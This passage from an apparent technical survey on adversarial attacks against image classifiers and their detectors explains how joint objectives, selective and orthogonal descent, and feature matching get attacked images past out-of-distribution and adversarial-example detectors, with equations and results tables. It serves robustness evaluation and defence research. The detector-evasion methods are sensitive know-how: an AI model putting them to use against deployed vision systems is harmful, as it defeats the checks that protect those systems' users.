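| Nearest neighbours | 69 | 86 | 56 | 58 | 48 |
| Mahalanobis | 84 | 80 | 99.95 | 49 | 90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83 | 86 | 95 | 65 | 51 |

The ImageNet figures are for ResNet-50, a standard image network. The published results for the 200-class subset and for the third network, Swin-T, are identical in every cell. This is almost certainly a copying error, so neither set is safe to use.

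The output scores did well against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and badly against PGD. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two classes, where the network gives both classes similar probabilities. The Mahalanobis score did better against PGD, probably because PGD overshoots and leaves the representation far from every class mean.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors are inadequate, and that only the two Mahalanobis scores partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on ResNet-50. Even "partly" is generous, because the ordinary Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53% against FGSM, and the relative one only 51% against masked PGD. The scores also missed many attacks where their AUROCs were good. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary Mahalanobis score still accepted 48% of the PGD images.

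The failures in this study are more informative than the successes. If a detector misses attacks that were not designed to evade it, an attacker who knows about it can do at least as well. But the 99.95% result shows only that PGD produces images with unusual scores when it is not adapted to evade the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector scores images could stop PGD earlier or add the distance to the loss.

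The study proposes four levels of testing:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that do not weaken them. FGSM is too weak to count.
2. Test on several datasets and networks, preferably including ImageNet, and not only on a small network trained on CIFAR-10.
3. Work out how the detector will counter an attacker who gets round obstacles in the defence, for example by approximating gradients that the detector hides.
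4. Test against adaptive attacks, and against unfamiliar images altered to look familiar.

The study's experiments correspond to the first two levels. Lorenz and colleagues ask future designers to meet at least the first, and they do not regard the fourth as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch unexpected inputs that arise by accident. A designer who claims that a detector stops attackers needs the fourth level, because only that level tests the detector against the attackers in the claim.

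### When closeness in a representation means closeness in the image

Scores computed from the inner layers rely on the assumption that if an image's representation lies near those of dogs, the image shows a dog. Training only partly ensures this, because it rewards the network for bringing its training images of dogs together but doesn't directly constrain which other images land among them.

The assumption cannot hold for every possible image because the representation has fewer values than the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, the network Lorenz and colleagues used for this dataset, has 512. Small changes to any image in at least 2,560 independent directions therefore leave the representation almost the same. Very different images can also share one representation. How much this helps an attacker depends on the perturbation budget.

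Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, stated the assumption explicitly and measured how well different representations satisfy it. They classified handwritten digits by their 75 nearest neighbours and recorded the average Euclidean distance an attacker had to move an input to change its label.

| Where the classifier looks for neighbours | Accuracy on clean digits | Average change needed |
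|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| Autoencoder, trained to rebuild the image | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| Ordinary classifier | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| Classifier trained to separate the classes more sharply | 99.4% | 1.71 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 97.3% | 3.04 |

Without adversarial training, the representations that sorted the digits best were also the easiest to attack. A network that moves all the 5s together and away from the 6s must turn some small differences between images into large differences between representations, and an attacker can exploit those small differences. Adversarial training recovered most of the lost robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy. The attack was a heuristic that probably missed the smallest changes that would work, so the true distances are probably shorter, and the gaps between the rows could change.

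Using several layers is partly an attempt to repair the assumption. Papernot and McDaniel argue that an attacker must match the training images at every layer, including the early ones, and so will struggle to keep the picture unchanged. But their score adds up the votes from all layers, so it doesn't require a match at every layer. In an example from Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the attacked 6 still had mostly 6s as neighbours in the first layer, but the votes from later layers outweighed those. A designer could require agreement at each layer separately, but that would also reject more clean images, because their neighbours have more varied labels in early layers than in later ones.

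## Writing an attack that fools the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who starts from an image of a known class needs one small change that produces both a wrong label and a score the detector accepts. Most detector scores are differentiable, or have a smooth substitute, so the attacker can follow their gradients just as PGD follows the gradient of the classifier's loss. An attacker who starts from an OOD image has an easier task, because they only need the detector to accept the image.

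### Moving the detector's score alone

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked the best detectors of the time in this way. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the unfamiliar ones came from CIFAR-10, which has photographs in the same style but different classes. The detector computed the Mahalanobis distance from an image's representation to the nearest class mean. The representations came from a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The detector separated the two collections with an AUROC of 97.98%, compared with about 96% for people.

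If s(x) is the distance, the attacker repeats the step

x ← x − α · sign(∇s(x))

to make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Changing the minus to a plus makes a familiar image look unfamiliar. Familiar images typically had a distance of about 1,000 and unfamiliar ones about 2,800. Fort's attack moved a photograph of an airplane from 2,800 to 600, and a photograph of a crab, which the detector should have accepted, from 1,000 to 2,800. The changes to both images were tiny.

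Fort then attacked 128 unfamiliar images, following the gradient of each score in turn. The table gives the AUROC in per cent before the attack and after a change of at most 1/255. The CLIP detector compares an image with the names of the familiar and unfamiliar classes.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11 | 71.84 |
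| CLIP with class names | 94.68 | below 10 |

After the attack, three of the four detectors usually rated an unfamiliar image as more normal than a familiar one. Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. With the relative Mahalanobis score, the two networks fell to about 69% and 70% separately, and to 79% when their scores were averaged. Fort recommended both the averaging and the relative score as easy partial remedies.

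Much of the attack's effect came from the size of the images, though. The transformer takes inputs of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32-by-32 photographs and let the attack change all 442,368 values of the enlarged image. When the attack could change only the original 3,072 values, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 93.11%, and the relative score's fell to 90.13%. That comparison used only 32 images, so the gap between the two scores means little. The attack also ran for only 30 steps, with an arbitrary step size. The results show that the gradient of a detector's score is easy to exploit, but they don't reliably indicate how far a determined attacker could move the score of a small image.

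### Adding the classifier

Lowering the detector's score is not enough if the image shows a known class. A photograph of a cat that becomes an even more typical cat gets accepted with the right label. The attacker therefore adds the classifier's loss to the objective:

minimise L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′), with x′ within distance ε of x

Here L(x′, t) is the classifier's loss for the target class t, and g(x′) is the detector's score minus its threshold, so the detector accepts x′ when g(x′) is negative. The weight λ sets how much lowering the detector's score matters relative to lowering the classifier's loss. Each PGD step moves the image along −(∇L + λ∇g), then projects it back to within the budget. An untargeted attacker replaces L with the negative of the loss for the correct label.

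Setting λ to 0 gives an ordinary attack that ignores the detector, and a very large λ gives Fort's attack, which ignores the classifier. The attacker can also build the second term from the distance to another image's representation, which is the basis of feature-matching attacks.

### Ten detectors and the choice of loss

Carlini and Wagner used objectives of this kind in their 2017 study of ten detectors from seven papers. They started from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the change instead of fixing a budget:

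minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z_i is the classifier's logit for class i. The loss ℓ falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and it stops falling once the target's logit is larger by κ. With κ = 0, the attack doesn't try to make the classifier more confident than it must be to choose the target class. A binary search finds the constant c.

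Some of the detectors were separate networks with an output Z_D(x) that is positive when they reject the input. Carlini and Wagner turned the classifier and such a detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "rejected", whose logit is

(Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_j(x)

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the largest logit exactly when the detector rejects. Suppose the ordinary logits are 2, 5 and 1. If the detector outputs 0.4, the extra logit is 7 and the combined system rejects the image. If it outputs −0.3, the extra logit is 3.5 and the system outputs the second class. An attack that makes the combined system output the target class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, without the attacker having to choose a λ.

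One of these networks caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. The combined attack got past it every time, and the average Euclidean change was only 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an undefended classifier. For another detector, which read the classifier's inner layers on CIFAR-10, the average change rose from 0.169 to 0.227 and was still invisible.

A third detector belongs to the similarity-based family. It measures how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input's representation in the last hidden layer, and it rejects inputs in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10 it failed without any adaptation by the attacker, since 80% of attacked images lay in denser regions than their originals. On handwritten digits it did catch ordinary attacks, so Carlini and Wagner added a second loss term:

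ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log D(x′) − η, 0)

D is the density and η is the median of −log D over the training images. The term becomes zero once the attacked image is more typical than half of the training images, so the search doesn't keep improving a score that is already good enough. They ran the attack in two phases. The first found a misclassified image while ignoring the detector, and the second started from that image and optimized both losses, with its own value of c.

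This attack evaded the detector with an average change of 3.81, large enough that people begin to notice it. The attacker didn't need to know the detector's exact reference images, because the attack succeeded with changes of the same size using 5% of the training data, none of which the detector used.

An attack can fail because its objective is poorly chosen, even when the detector is weak. One detector runs the classifier many times with dropout, which switches off random units, and rejects inputs whose predictions vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with the extra-class formula, it still caught 60% of the attacked images, which made it look fairly effective. They traced the failure to their objective. The detector computes its score from probabilities, not logits, so the size of the score varies enormously during the search, and no single c suits the whole search. They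 switched to a loss that averages ℓ over several fixed copies of the random network, and 98% of the attacks then succeeded.

By their count, five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker who knew them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The dropout detector was the hardest to fool. On CIFAR-10, it forced attackers to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

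### Why a single λ often fails

PGD works well on a classifier alone because one of its two conditions is easy to meet. A single simple operation returns an image to the budget, so the search only has to optimize the classifier's loss. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that a detector adds a second hard condition. The weighted sum combines the classifier and detector losses into one number, which can improve even while the attack still fails to fool one of them.

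They call the first result "perturbation waste". Suppose the classifier's part of the objective is the rival class's lead over the target class, which must be negative for the attack to succeed. We can then compare two images at λ = 1.

| | Rival's lead over the target | Detector score minus threshold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | −6 | −5 |
| Image B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Only image B fools both the classifier and the detector, but the search chooses image A because its sum is lower. Image A's sum is lower because its detector score is far below the threshold, even though the classifier still outputs the original label. With a λ of 0.1, the sums would be 0.4 for image A and −0.55 for image B, so the search would choose image B.

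The second problem arises when the gradients oppose each other, so that a step that helps with one condition hurts the other. Let a and b be the lengths of the classifier's and detector's gradients, and let −r be the cosine of the angle between them, with r between 0 and 1. A small step along −(∇L + λ∇g) lowers both parts of the objective only if

r · a/b < λ < (1/r) · a/b

If the gradients have equal length and r = 0.6, λ must lie between 0.6 and 1.67. If the classifier's gradient then becomes ten times shorter, which can happen as the target label becomes more likely, λ must lie between 0.06 and 0.167. A λ of 1, which worked at the start of the search, now makes every step undo some of the progress on the classifier. The suitable range also differs from image to image. Bryniarski and colleagues note that in the worst case no fixed λ works for an entire search.

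### Selective and orthogonal descent

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, drops λ and works on one condition at a time:

1. Run the classifier on the current image.
2. If the label is not yet the target, take a step that lowers the classifier's loss.
3. If the label is the target, take a step that lowers the detector's score.
4. Return the image to the budget and repeat.

The search works on the detector only while the classifier is wrong. It may cross the boundary between the two labels many times, so a tester should save any image that fools both the classifier and the detector and not rely on the last one. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, use a variant that also stops working on the detector once the detector accepts the image. When the image fools neither, their variant works on both.

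Selective descent still has trouble with opposing gradients, because each step on the classifier may undo the last step on the detector. Orthogonal gradient descent follows the same four steps but first removes from the chosen gradient its component along the other one. The directions are

- for a step on the classifier, v = ∇L − (∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g
- for a step on the detector, v = ∇g − (∇g·∇L / ‖∇L‖²) ∇L

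and the image moves along −v.

The formula printed in the paper can mislead anyone implementing the method. Bryniarski and colleagues write the classifier's direction as ∇L − proj_{∇L} ∇g. In the usual notation, proj_{∇L} ∇g is the detector's gradient projected onto the classifier's gradient, so subtracting it from ∇L leaves a vector that points along the classifier's gradient or directly against it. The correction would then not remove the component along the detector's gradient. Beneath the formula, they explain that the step should be orthogonal to the other gradient, as both directions above are. Lapid and colleagues repeat the ambiguous notation.

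Take an image with only two values, a classifier gradient of (2, 1) and a detector gradient of (−2, 0). A plain descent step on the classifier moves the image along (−2, −1). To first order, the change in each quantity is the dot product of its gradient with the step, multiplied by the step size α:

- The classifier's loss changes by (2, 1)·(−2, −1) = −5.
- The detector's score changes by (−2, 0)·(−2, −1) = +4.

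The step lowers the classifier's loss but raises the detector's score. To correct this, the attacker subtracts from (2, 1) its component along the detector's gradient, (−2, 0). The dot product is −4 and the squared length of the detector's gradient is 4, so the component is −1 · (−2, 0) = (2, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1). The image now moves along (0, −1), which lowers the classifier's loss by 1 per unit of α, a fifth of the earlier rate, and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

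The corrected direction (0, 1) is also the sum of the two gradients, which is the joint objective's direction at λ = 1. In general, a classifier step in orthogonal descent is a joint step with λ = −∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖², recomputed each time. If the detector's gradient were (−20, 0), the correction would use λ = 0.1 and again give (0, 1). With λ fixed at 1, the direction would be (−18, 1), and moving against it would raise the classifier's loss.

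The correction keeps the other quantity constant only for small steps. Projecting back to the budget can change that quantity, as can the sign operation that PGD normally uses under the maximum-change norm. For instance, (2, 1) is orthogonal to (1, −2), but its sign, (1, 1), is not. The correction can also discard useful progress. If the detector's gradient were (2, 0), a plain step along (−2, −1) would lower both the loss and the score, but the correction would still remove the part the two gradients share, leaving (0, 1).

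### Four defences and eighteen simple detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published defences that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence trains the network to respond strongly to planted patterns. These lure an attacker's search, and the detector rejects images that activate the network as the patterns do.
- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network to recognise attacked images from the classifier's inner activations.
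- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which receives a transformed copy of the image.
- The steganalysis detector checks patterns between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at a false-positive rate of 5% and a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 steps out of 255. The first column of results comes from the original evaluations.

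| Defence | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

With a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, at least one of the methods reached 100% success against each defence. The attacks on the first three defences, which used CIFAR-10, took a few minutes on one graphics processor. The designers of the honeypot defence and of dense-layer analysis checked the attacked images and confirmed that the attacks worked. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced that detector's original classifier with a small neural network.

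Neither method is always better. Orthogonal descent was less than half as successful as selective descent against dense-layer analysis, perhaps because it discarded steps that would have helped with both conditions. But it did better against the honeypot defence at a false-positive rate of 50%, with a success rate of 93% compared with 50.5% for selective descent. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the attack blindly to other defences.

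The new attacks break the defences. The table compares them with the original evaluations but doesn't include a joint attack with a well-chosen λ, so the gains may come as much from targeting the detector properly as from the new step rules.

Lapid and colleagues later used both methods on simpler detectors, which were ordinary image networks trained to tell clean images from PGD-attacked ones. They trained 18 detectors, one for each pairing of six network designs with three datasets. All 18 had an AUROC of 100% against PGD, the kind of attack they were trained on. Against selective and orthogonal descent, 15 of them had an AUROC of 0%, meaning they rated every attacked image as more normal than every clean one. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual size for CIFAR-10, but that matters little because the plain PGD attack had the same budget and never evaded the detectors.

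### Sweeping λ on TriScore

A tester who prefers the joint objective can try many values of λ. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) published such a sweep in *TriScore* for their own detector of the same name. The detector combines an energy score, an estimate of how close the image is to a change of label, and a measure of how much the prediction changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Against ten attacks that ignored the detector, its average AUROC ranged from 62% to 72% across four ImageNet networks and was the highest of 16 detectors on each network.

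Their adaptive attack raised the classifier's loss for the correct label while lowering the TriScore. They scaled both gradients to length 1 before adding them, so λ did not have to make up for differences in size. They ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 on 2,000 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images that the network misclassified and the detector accepted, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

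| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

With the best λ for each network, 86% to 99% of the attacks succeeded. At those settings the attack fooled the classifier on at least 99.7% of the images it had originally labelled correctly, so nearly all the failures were images the detector caught. These figures are a lower limit on what an attacker can do, because each search ran once and every image had to use the same λ. The same attacked images also got past several standard detectors at least 99% of the time, including the energy score and the maximum softmax probability. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore is not robust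 to an attacker who knows about it.

A tester who had tried only λ = 4 would have reported an undetected rate of 15% to 24%. Even that would have overstated the attack's effect, because the networks had already mislabelled 24.4%, 14.7%, 20.0% and 19.0% of the clean images, in the order of the table, nearly the same as the results at λ = 4. The attack had probably changed hardly any labels, because it used nearly all of its budget on the detector. After excluding the images that were wrong from the start, the tester would have concluded that TriScore stops almost every attack.

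The obvious default of λ = 1 would also have misled a tester. On ResNet-50 it succeeded 70.7% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the attack that ignored the detector, which would have wrongly suggested that knowing about the detector doesn't help an attacker. Testing only with λ = 0 would have made Swin-T look like the safest of the four networks, with 16.3% of attacks undetected, but at λ = 0.5 it was the most vulnerable, with 99.3% undetected.

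## Copying the internal representation of another class

An attacker who combines the classifier's loss with the detector's score has to balance the two. A feature-matching attack avoids this by using a single target, the latent representation of a real image from another class. The system already accepts that image under the label the attacker wants, and it should treat any image with the same representation the same way.

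### A source image and a guide image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the attack. The attacker chooses a source image x to alter, a guide image x_t from another class, and a layer of the network. If h(x) is that layer's representation of x, the attack solves

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖², with x′ within distance ε of x

The objective contains neither the classifier's loss nor the detector's score, so there is no λ to choose. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts this with earlier attacks, which worked on the network's logits or probabilities.

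Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, each with a source and a guide. They altered the source, within a budget of 10/255, to match the guide in the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an early image network. CaffeNet never gave the attacked image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. On other networks, the latter figure was 97% to 100%. By the researchers' own judgement, the guide was not visible in any of the attacked images.

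The attack copied much more than the label. In 71% of the CaffeNet pairs, the attacked image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, so a detector that checks neighbours' labels at that layer would count the same votes for both. The attacked image's representation was also typical of those around it, since it fitted a Gaussian model of the guide's neighbours well. Images altered only to change the label fitted such a model poorly.

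The attack worked much better on late layers than on early ones. The table gives the distance remaining between the attacked image and the guide, as a share of the original distance between the source and the guide.

| Budget | Second convolutional layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 79% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 66% | 12% |
| 15/255 | 57% | 7% |
| 25/255 | 45% | 5% |

CaffeNet's input has 154,587 values. An attacker has far more freedom when matching the network's last hidden layer, which has only 4,096 values, than when matching its second convolutional layer, which has 186,624. Layer size is not the only factor, though, since the attack came closer to the target representation on a layer with 64,896 values than on one with 43,264.

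Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, that many tiny changes add up, does not account for this attack. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, at least 80% of the distance always remained. They also attacked networks with random weights. At 10/255, the attack left 12% of the distance in the last hidden layer of one of these networks, the same as in the trained network. The weakness may therefore come from the network's design rather than from what it has learned.

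### What a detector can still measure

If the match is exact, then h(x′) = h(x_t), and any score s computed only from h satisfies s(h(x′)) = s(h(x_t)), however complicated s is. A detector that relies only on such a score therefore accepts the attacked image whenever it accepts the guide.

Real matches are approximate, but the attacker can allow for the error by choosing a guide well inside the accepted region. For the Mahalanobis distance d to a class mean μ, the triangle inequality gives

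d(h(x′), μ) ≤ d(h(x_t), μ) + d(h(x′), h(x_t))

If the threshold is 3 and the guide lies at distance 2, the detector accepts every image whose representation is within distance 1 of the guide's. These are Mahalanobis distances, so the attacker must measure the matching error the same way. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 along a direction with a variance of 0.01 is a Mahalanobis distance of 5, so a match that is close in Euclidean distance could still fail. An attacker who knows the covariance matrix can include it in the matching objective.

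An exact match at one layer also produces a match at every later layer, unless the network has connections that bypass the matched one, but earlier layers can still differ. Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the representations at several layers. The reconstructions from early layers still resembled the source, while those from later layers resembled the guide. A detector that uses the early layers may therefore detect the attack.

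So may a detector that compares the input's pixels with a reconstruction, because the decoder should produce something like the guide.

### Matching logits under noise

Tramèr and colleagues used feature matching to break The Odds are Odd, a detector that relies on adversarial examples being more sensitive to noise than clean images. The detector measures the gap between the predicted class's logit and each other class's logit. It then adds random noise to the image many times and measures how much each gap shrinks on average. It rejects the image if any gap shrinks too much.

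The following invented numbers show why the detector catches ordinary attacks. Suppose the threshold is a drop of 2.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attacked with PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Attacked with the smallest change that flips the label | 0.2 | −4 | 4.2 |

PGD gives the wrong class a large lead that noise can shrink, and an attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image so close to the class boundary that noise easily flips the label back. The detector's designers had also tried a PGD attack averaged over the noise, but it still produced abnormally large leads.

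Tramèr and colleagues copied the logits of a clean image from another class, so the attacked image's top logit led the others by a normal margin. The defence's reported detection rate was 71.4% for attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The logit-matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacked images with one source of noise and 10% with ten.

It still caught some because it reads the logits of the noisy copies as well, and the attack had matched only those of the image itself. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching objective over the noise δ:

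minimise the average over δ of ‖z(x′ + δ) − z(x_t)‖²

Here z is the vector of logits. The detector now caught none of the attacks, even though it rejects some clean images.

### A generative classifier that never reads the pixels

Another defence in the same study looks much harder to attack. For each class, an encoder turns the input into random latent vectors, and two decoders reconstruct the input and the label from them. The system combines four terms, including the reconstruction error, into a logit for the class. A detector rejects the input if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of the predicted class.

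Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only the label term mattered much, because the others hardly varied between classes. Attacking that term with PGD reduced accuracy to below 5% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Although the attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the attacked digits and 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

They next tried to lower the detector's score directly, but this was slow and failed. Making the label decoder's output match its output for a clean image of another class worked much better, and got past both the classifier and the detector 99% of the time on CIFAR-10.

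The CIFAR-10 version of the defence first passes the image through part of VGG, a standard pretrained network, and everything after that works on VGG's features. An even simpler attack therefore only had to match these features to those of a clean image, and it succeeded every time. The reconstruction term could not prevent this, because it compared the features with rebuilt features and never used the pixels. For reconstruction to tie the representation to the image, the defence has to rebuild the image itself.

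The defence makes random choices each time it runs, and on handwritten digits each attacked image had a 90% chance of fooling it. The attack's 10% failure rate is weak evidence of robustness, because the defence also misclassified clean digits up to 10% of the time when run repeatedly. With the randomness fixed, a PGD attack that stopped as soon as it fooled both the classifier and the detector succeeded on every digit.

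### Matching whole sets of images at every layer

A guide that is close at one layer may be far away at another. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) ranked CIFAR-10 photographs of horses by their distance from photographs of ships at different layers of a ResNet-50. The correlation between the rankings was 0.77 for the second and fifth layers, but only 0.16 for the second and fourteenth.

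Feature matching places each attacked image near one guide, but the set as a whole can still be distributed differently from clean images. This difference matters most for detectors that test a whole set of inputs at once. When Kaya and colleagues matched the last hidden layer, a detector at that layer caught none of the sets of 100 attacked images, but a detector at another layer caught all of them. Matching every layer to the same guide did not solve the problem.

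Their alternative, the statistical indistinguishability attack, alters many images together so that their representations follow the same distribution as those of clean images. It uses a kernel, which measures the similarity of two images a and b at layer i:

k_i(a, b) = exp(−‖h_i(a) − h_i(b)‖² / 2σ_i²)

The kernel is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ_i. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. It is close to zero when the sets have the same distribution. The attack then solves

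minimise γ · Σ_i MMD_i(guide images, attacked images) + Σ_j L(x′_j, t_j)

The first sum covers all layers, and the second adds up the classifier's loss for each attacked image and its target class. The attack alters 250 images at a time, using 200 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255).

Unlike feature matching, this attack has a tunable weight, γ. With γ = 1, every attack fooled the classifier, but SAMMD, the strongest published set detector at the time, caught 20% of the sets of 300 images. Raising γ to 32 reduced SAMMD's detection rate to 6%, and 97% of attacks still fooled the classifier. With γ = 128, SAMMD caught almost no sets, but only 58% of attacks fooled the classifier.

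Kaya and colleagues tested three network designs on CIFAR-10 and on a small version of ImageNet. Between 94% and 100% of attacks reached their target class. With sets of 300 images, the best single-layer detector caught 4% to 9% of them, not much above the false alarm rate. SAMMD caught more in one case, 28% of the sets against a VGG network. It needed only 30 images to catch ordinary PGD every time.

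SAMMD did better with more data, catching 78% of the sets when it had 2,000 attacked images, half of them for tuning. Few defenders will have that many, and these detectors also assume that a set is either entirely attacked or entirely clean.

The same attack weakened four detectors that check one image at a time. The table gives each detector's false-positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. Random guessing would give a false-positive rate of 95%.

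| Detector | PGD | Statistical indistinguishability attack |
|---|---|---|
| Density in the last hidden layer | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender, which fits Gaussian mixtures to the same layer | 34% | 92% |
| The Odds are Odd | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA, which combines nearest-neighbour statistics from all layers | 83% | 90% |

All four detectors were already poor against PGD, and JTLA was not far from guessing, so the new attack had limited room to make them worse. Still, it brought all four close to guessing without being adapted to any of them. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed specifically for The Odds are Odd appears to have been more effective against that detector.

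The attack also worked on unfamiliar images. ReAct, an OOD detector based on the energy score, had a false-positive rate of 19% at the same kind of threshold when separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. Changing the house numbers by at most 0.01 raised the rate to 95%.

### An attacker who cannot choose the direction

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) studies networks in which small changes to an image can move its representation a long way. It shows that whether a detector can still work depends on whether the attacker can choose where the representation goes. In the paper's model, the attacker may move the representation any distance, but only along random directions. With one direction, the attacker can reach any point on a random line through the original representation, and with two, any point on a random plane through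 it.

If a classifier must label every input, even an attacker limited to a single random line succeeds with a probability of about one half or more on nearly every example of at least one class. This holds whatever the shape of the classifier's decision regions. The proof uses a very large ball in the space of representations. At least one class fills no more than half of it. An example of that class lies near the centre relative to the ball's size, so a line from it in a random direction enters another class's region at least about half the time.

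Allowing the classifier to abstain changes the result. Balcan and colleagues use a rule that gives an input the label of its nearest training image if that image is within distance τ, and rejects the input otherwise. The attacker now has to land within τ of a training image from a wrong class. If there are m training images, the nearest one from a wrong class is at distance r, and the representation has n values, an attacker with one random line succeeds with probability at most

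m · (τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹

when τ is much smaller than r. Suppose τ is a tenth of r. The bound for each training image is 1 in 10 if the representation has two values, 1 in 100 if it has three, and 1 in 10⁵¹¹ if it has 512. In a space with many dimensions, a random line almost never passes near a particular small target.

Real representations do not separate the classes so cleanly. Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with a network trained to bring images of the same class together and push other classes away. An attacker with one random line defeated an ordinary linear classifier on every image. The nearest-neighbour rule with τ = 2 reduced the error to 33.4%. Deleting training images within distance τ of another class reduced it to 4.8%, while the rule rejected 3.3% of clean images. The rule mislabelled 4.1% of images without any attack, so the attacker did not cause most of the remaining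 errors.

The experiment moved representations directly, without altering any images. It therefore tests how the rule performs under the model's assumption about the attacker, but not whether that assumption holds. Balcan and colleagues state that no defence of this kind can work if the attacker can move the representation in every direction.

White-box attackers seem able to move the representation in almost any direction. Sabour and colleagues picked guide images at random and removed 88% of the distance to them in CaffeNet's last hidden layer. An attacker confined to k random directions out of n can typically reduce the distance only to √(1 − k/n) of its original value. Reducing it to 12% would therefore take about 4,040 of the layer's 4,096 directions, but the theory applies only when k is much smaller than n.

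The assumption is more plausible for black-box attackers. Without access to the network, they can still move the representation but have much less control over where it ends up. When Sabour and colleagues passed their attacked images to other networks, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class. When Kaya and colleagues transferred their attack between two ResNet-50 networks, it reached its target class 46% of the time. The best single-layer detector caught 84% of the sets of 100 images, compared with 3% when the attacker had access to the network.

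### Why the image can keep its appearance

A similarity-based detector forces a meaningful change only if, for every image within the budget that still looks like the source, either the detector rejects its representation or the classifier labels it correctly. Ordinary training does not ensure this. Sabour and colleagues found photographs that looked like the source but had nearly the same late-layer representation as an unrelated guide image. A threshold on that layer strict enough to reject these photographs would also reject many real images of the guide's class.

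The conclusion is less secure for small or simple images. On handwritten digits and low-resolution photographs, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. They suggested that network depth or image type might be responsible. The later matching attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded within about 8/255, so low resolution alone does not protect a detector, but neither of those studies asked people what the altered images showed. Matching is also harder on adversarially trained networks, whose representations are approximately invertible, as Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*.

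## Checking whether a failed attack shows a strong defence

An attack's low success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is badly built. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference in 2018, all presented as robust against white-box attackers. Seven had good results because their gradients were missing, random or misleading, which kept attacks like PGD from searching properly. Better attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. A tester therefore has to test the attack as well as the defence.

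### Six checks on the attack

Most of these checks come from Athalye and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues add the requirement on the loss and the comparison with an attack that ignores the detector.

| Check | Result if the attack works | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the budget | Every attack succeeds | A bug, an unusable gradient or the wrong loss |
| Enlarge the budget | Success rises | The search is stuck |
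| Allow more steps and restarts | Success levels off | The search stopped too early |
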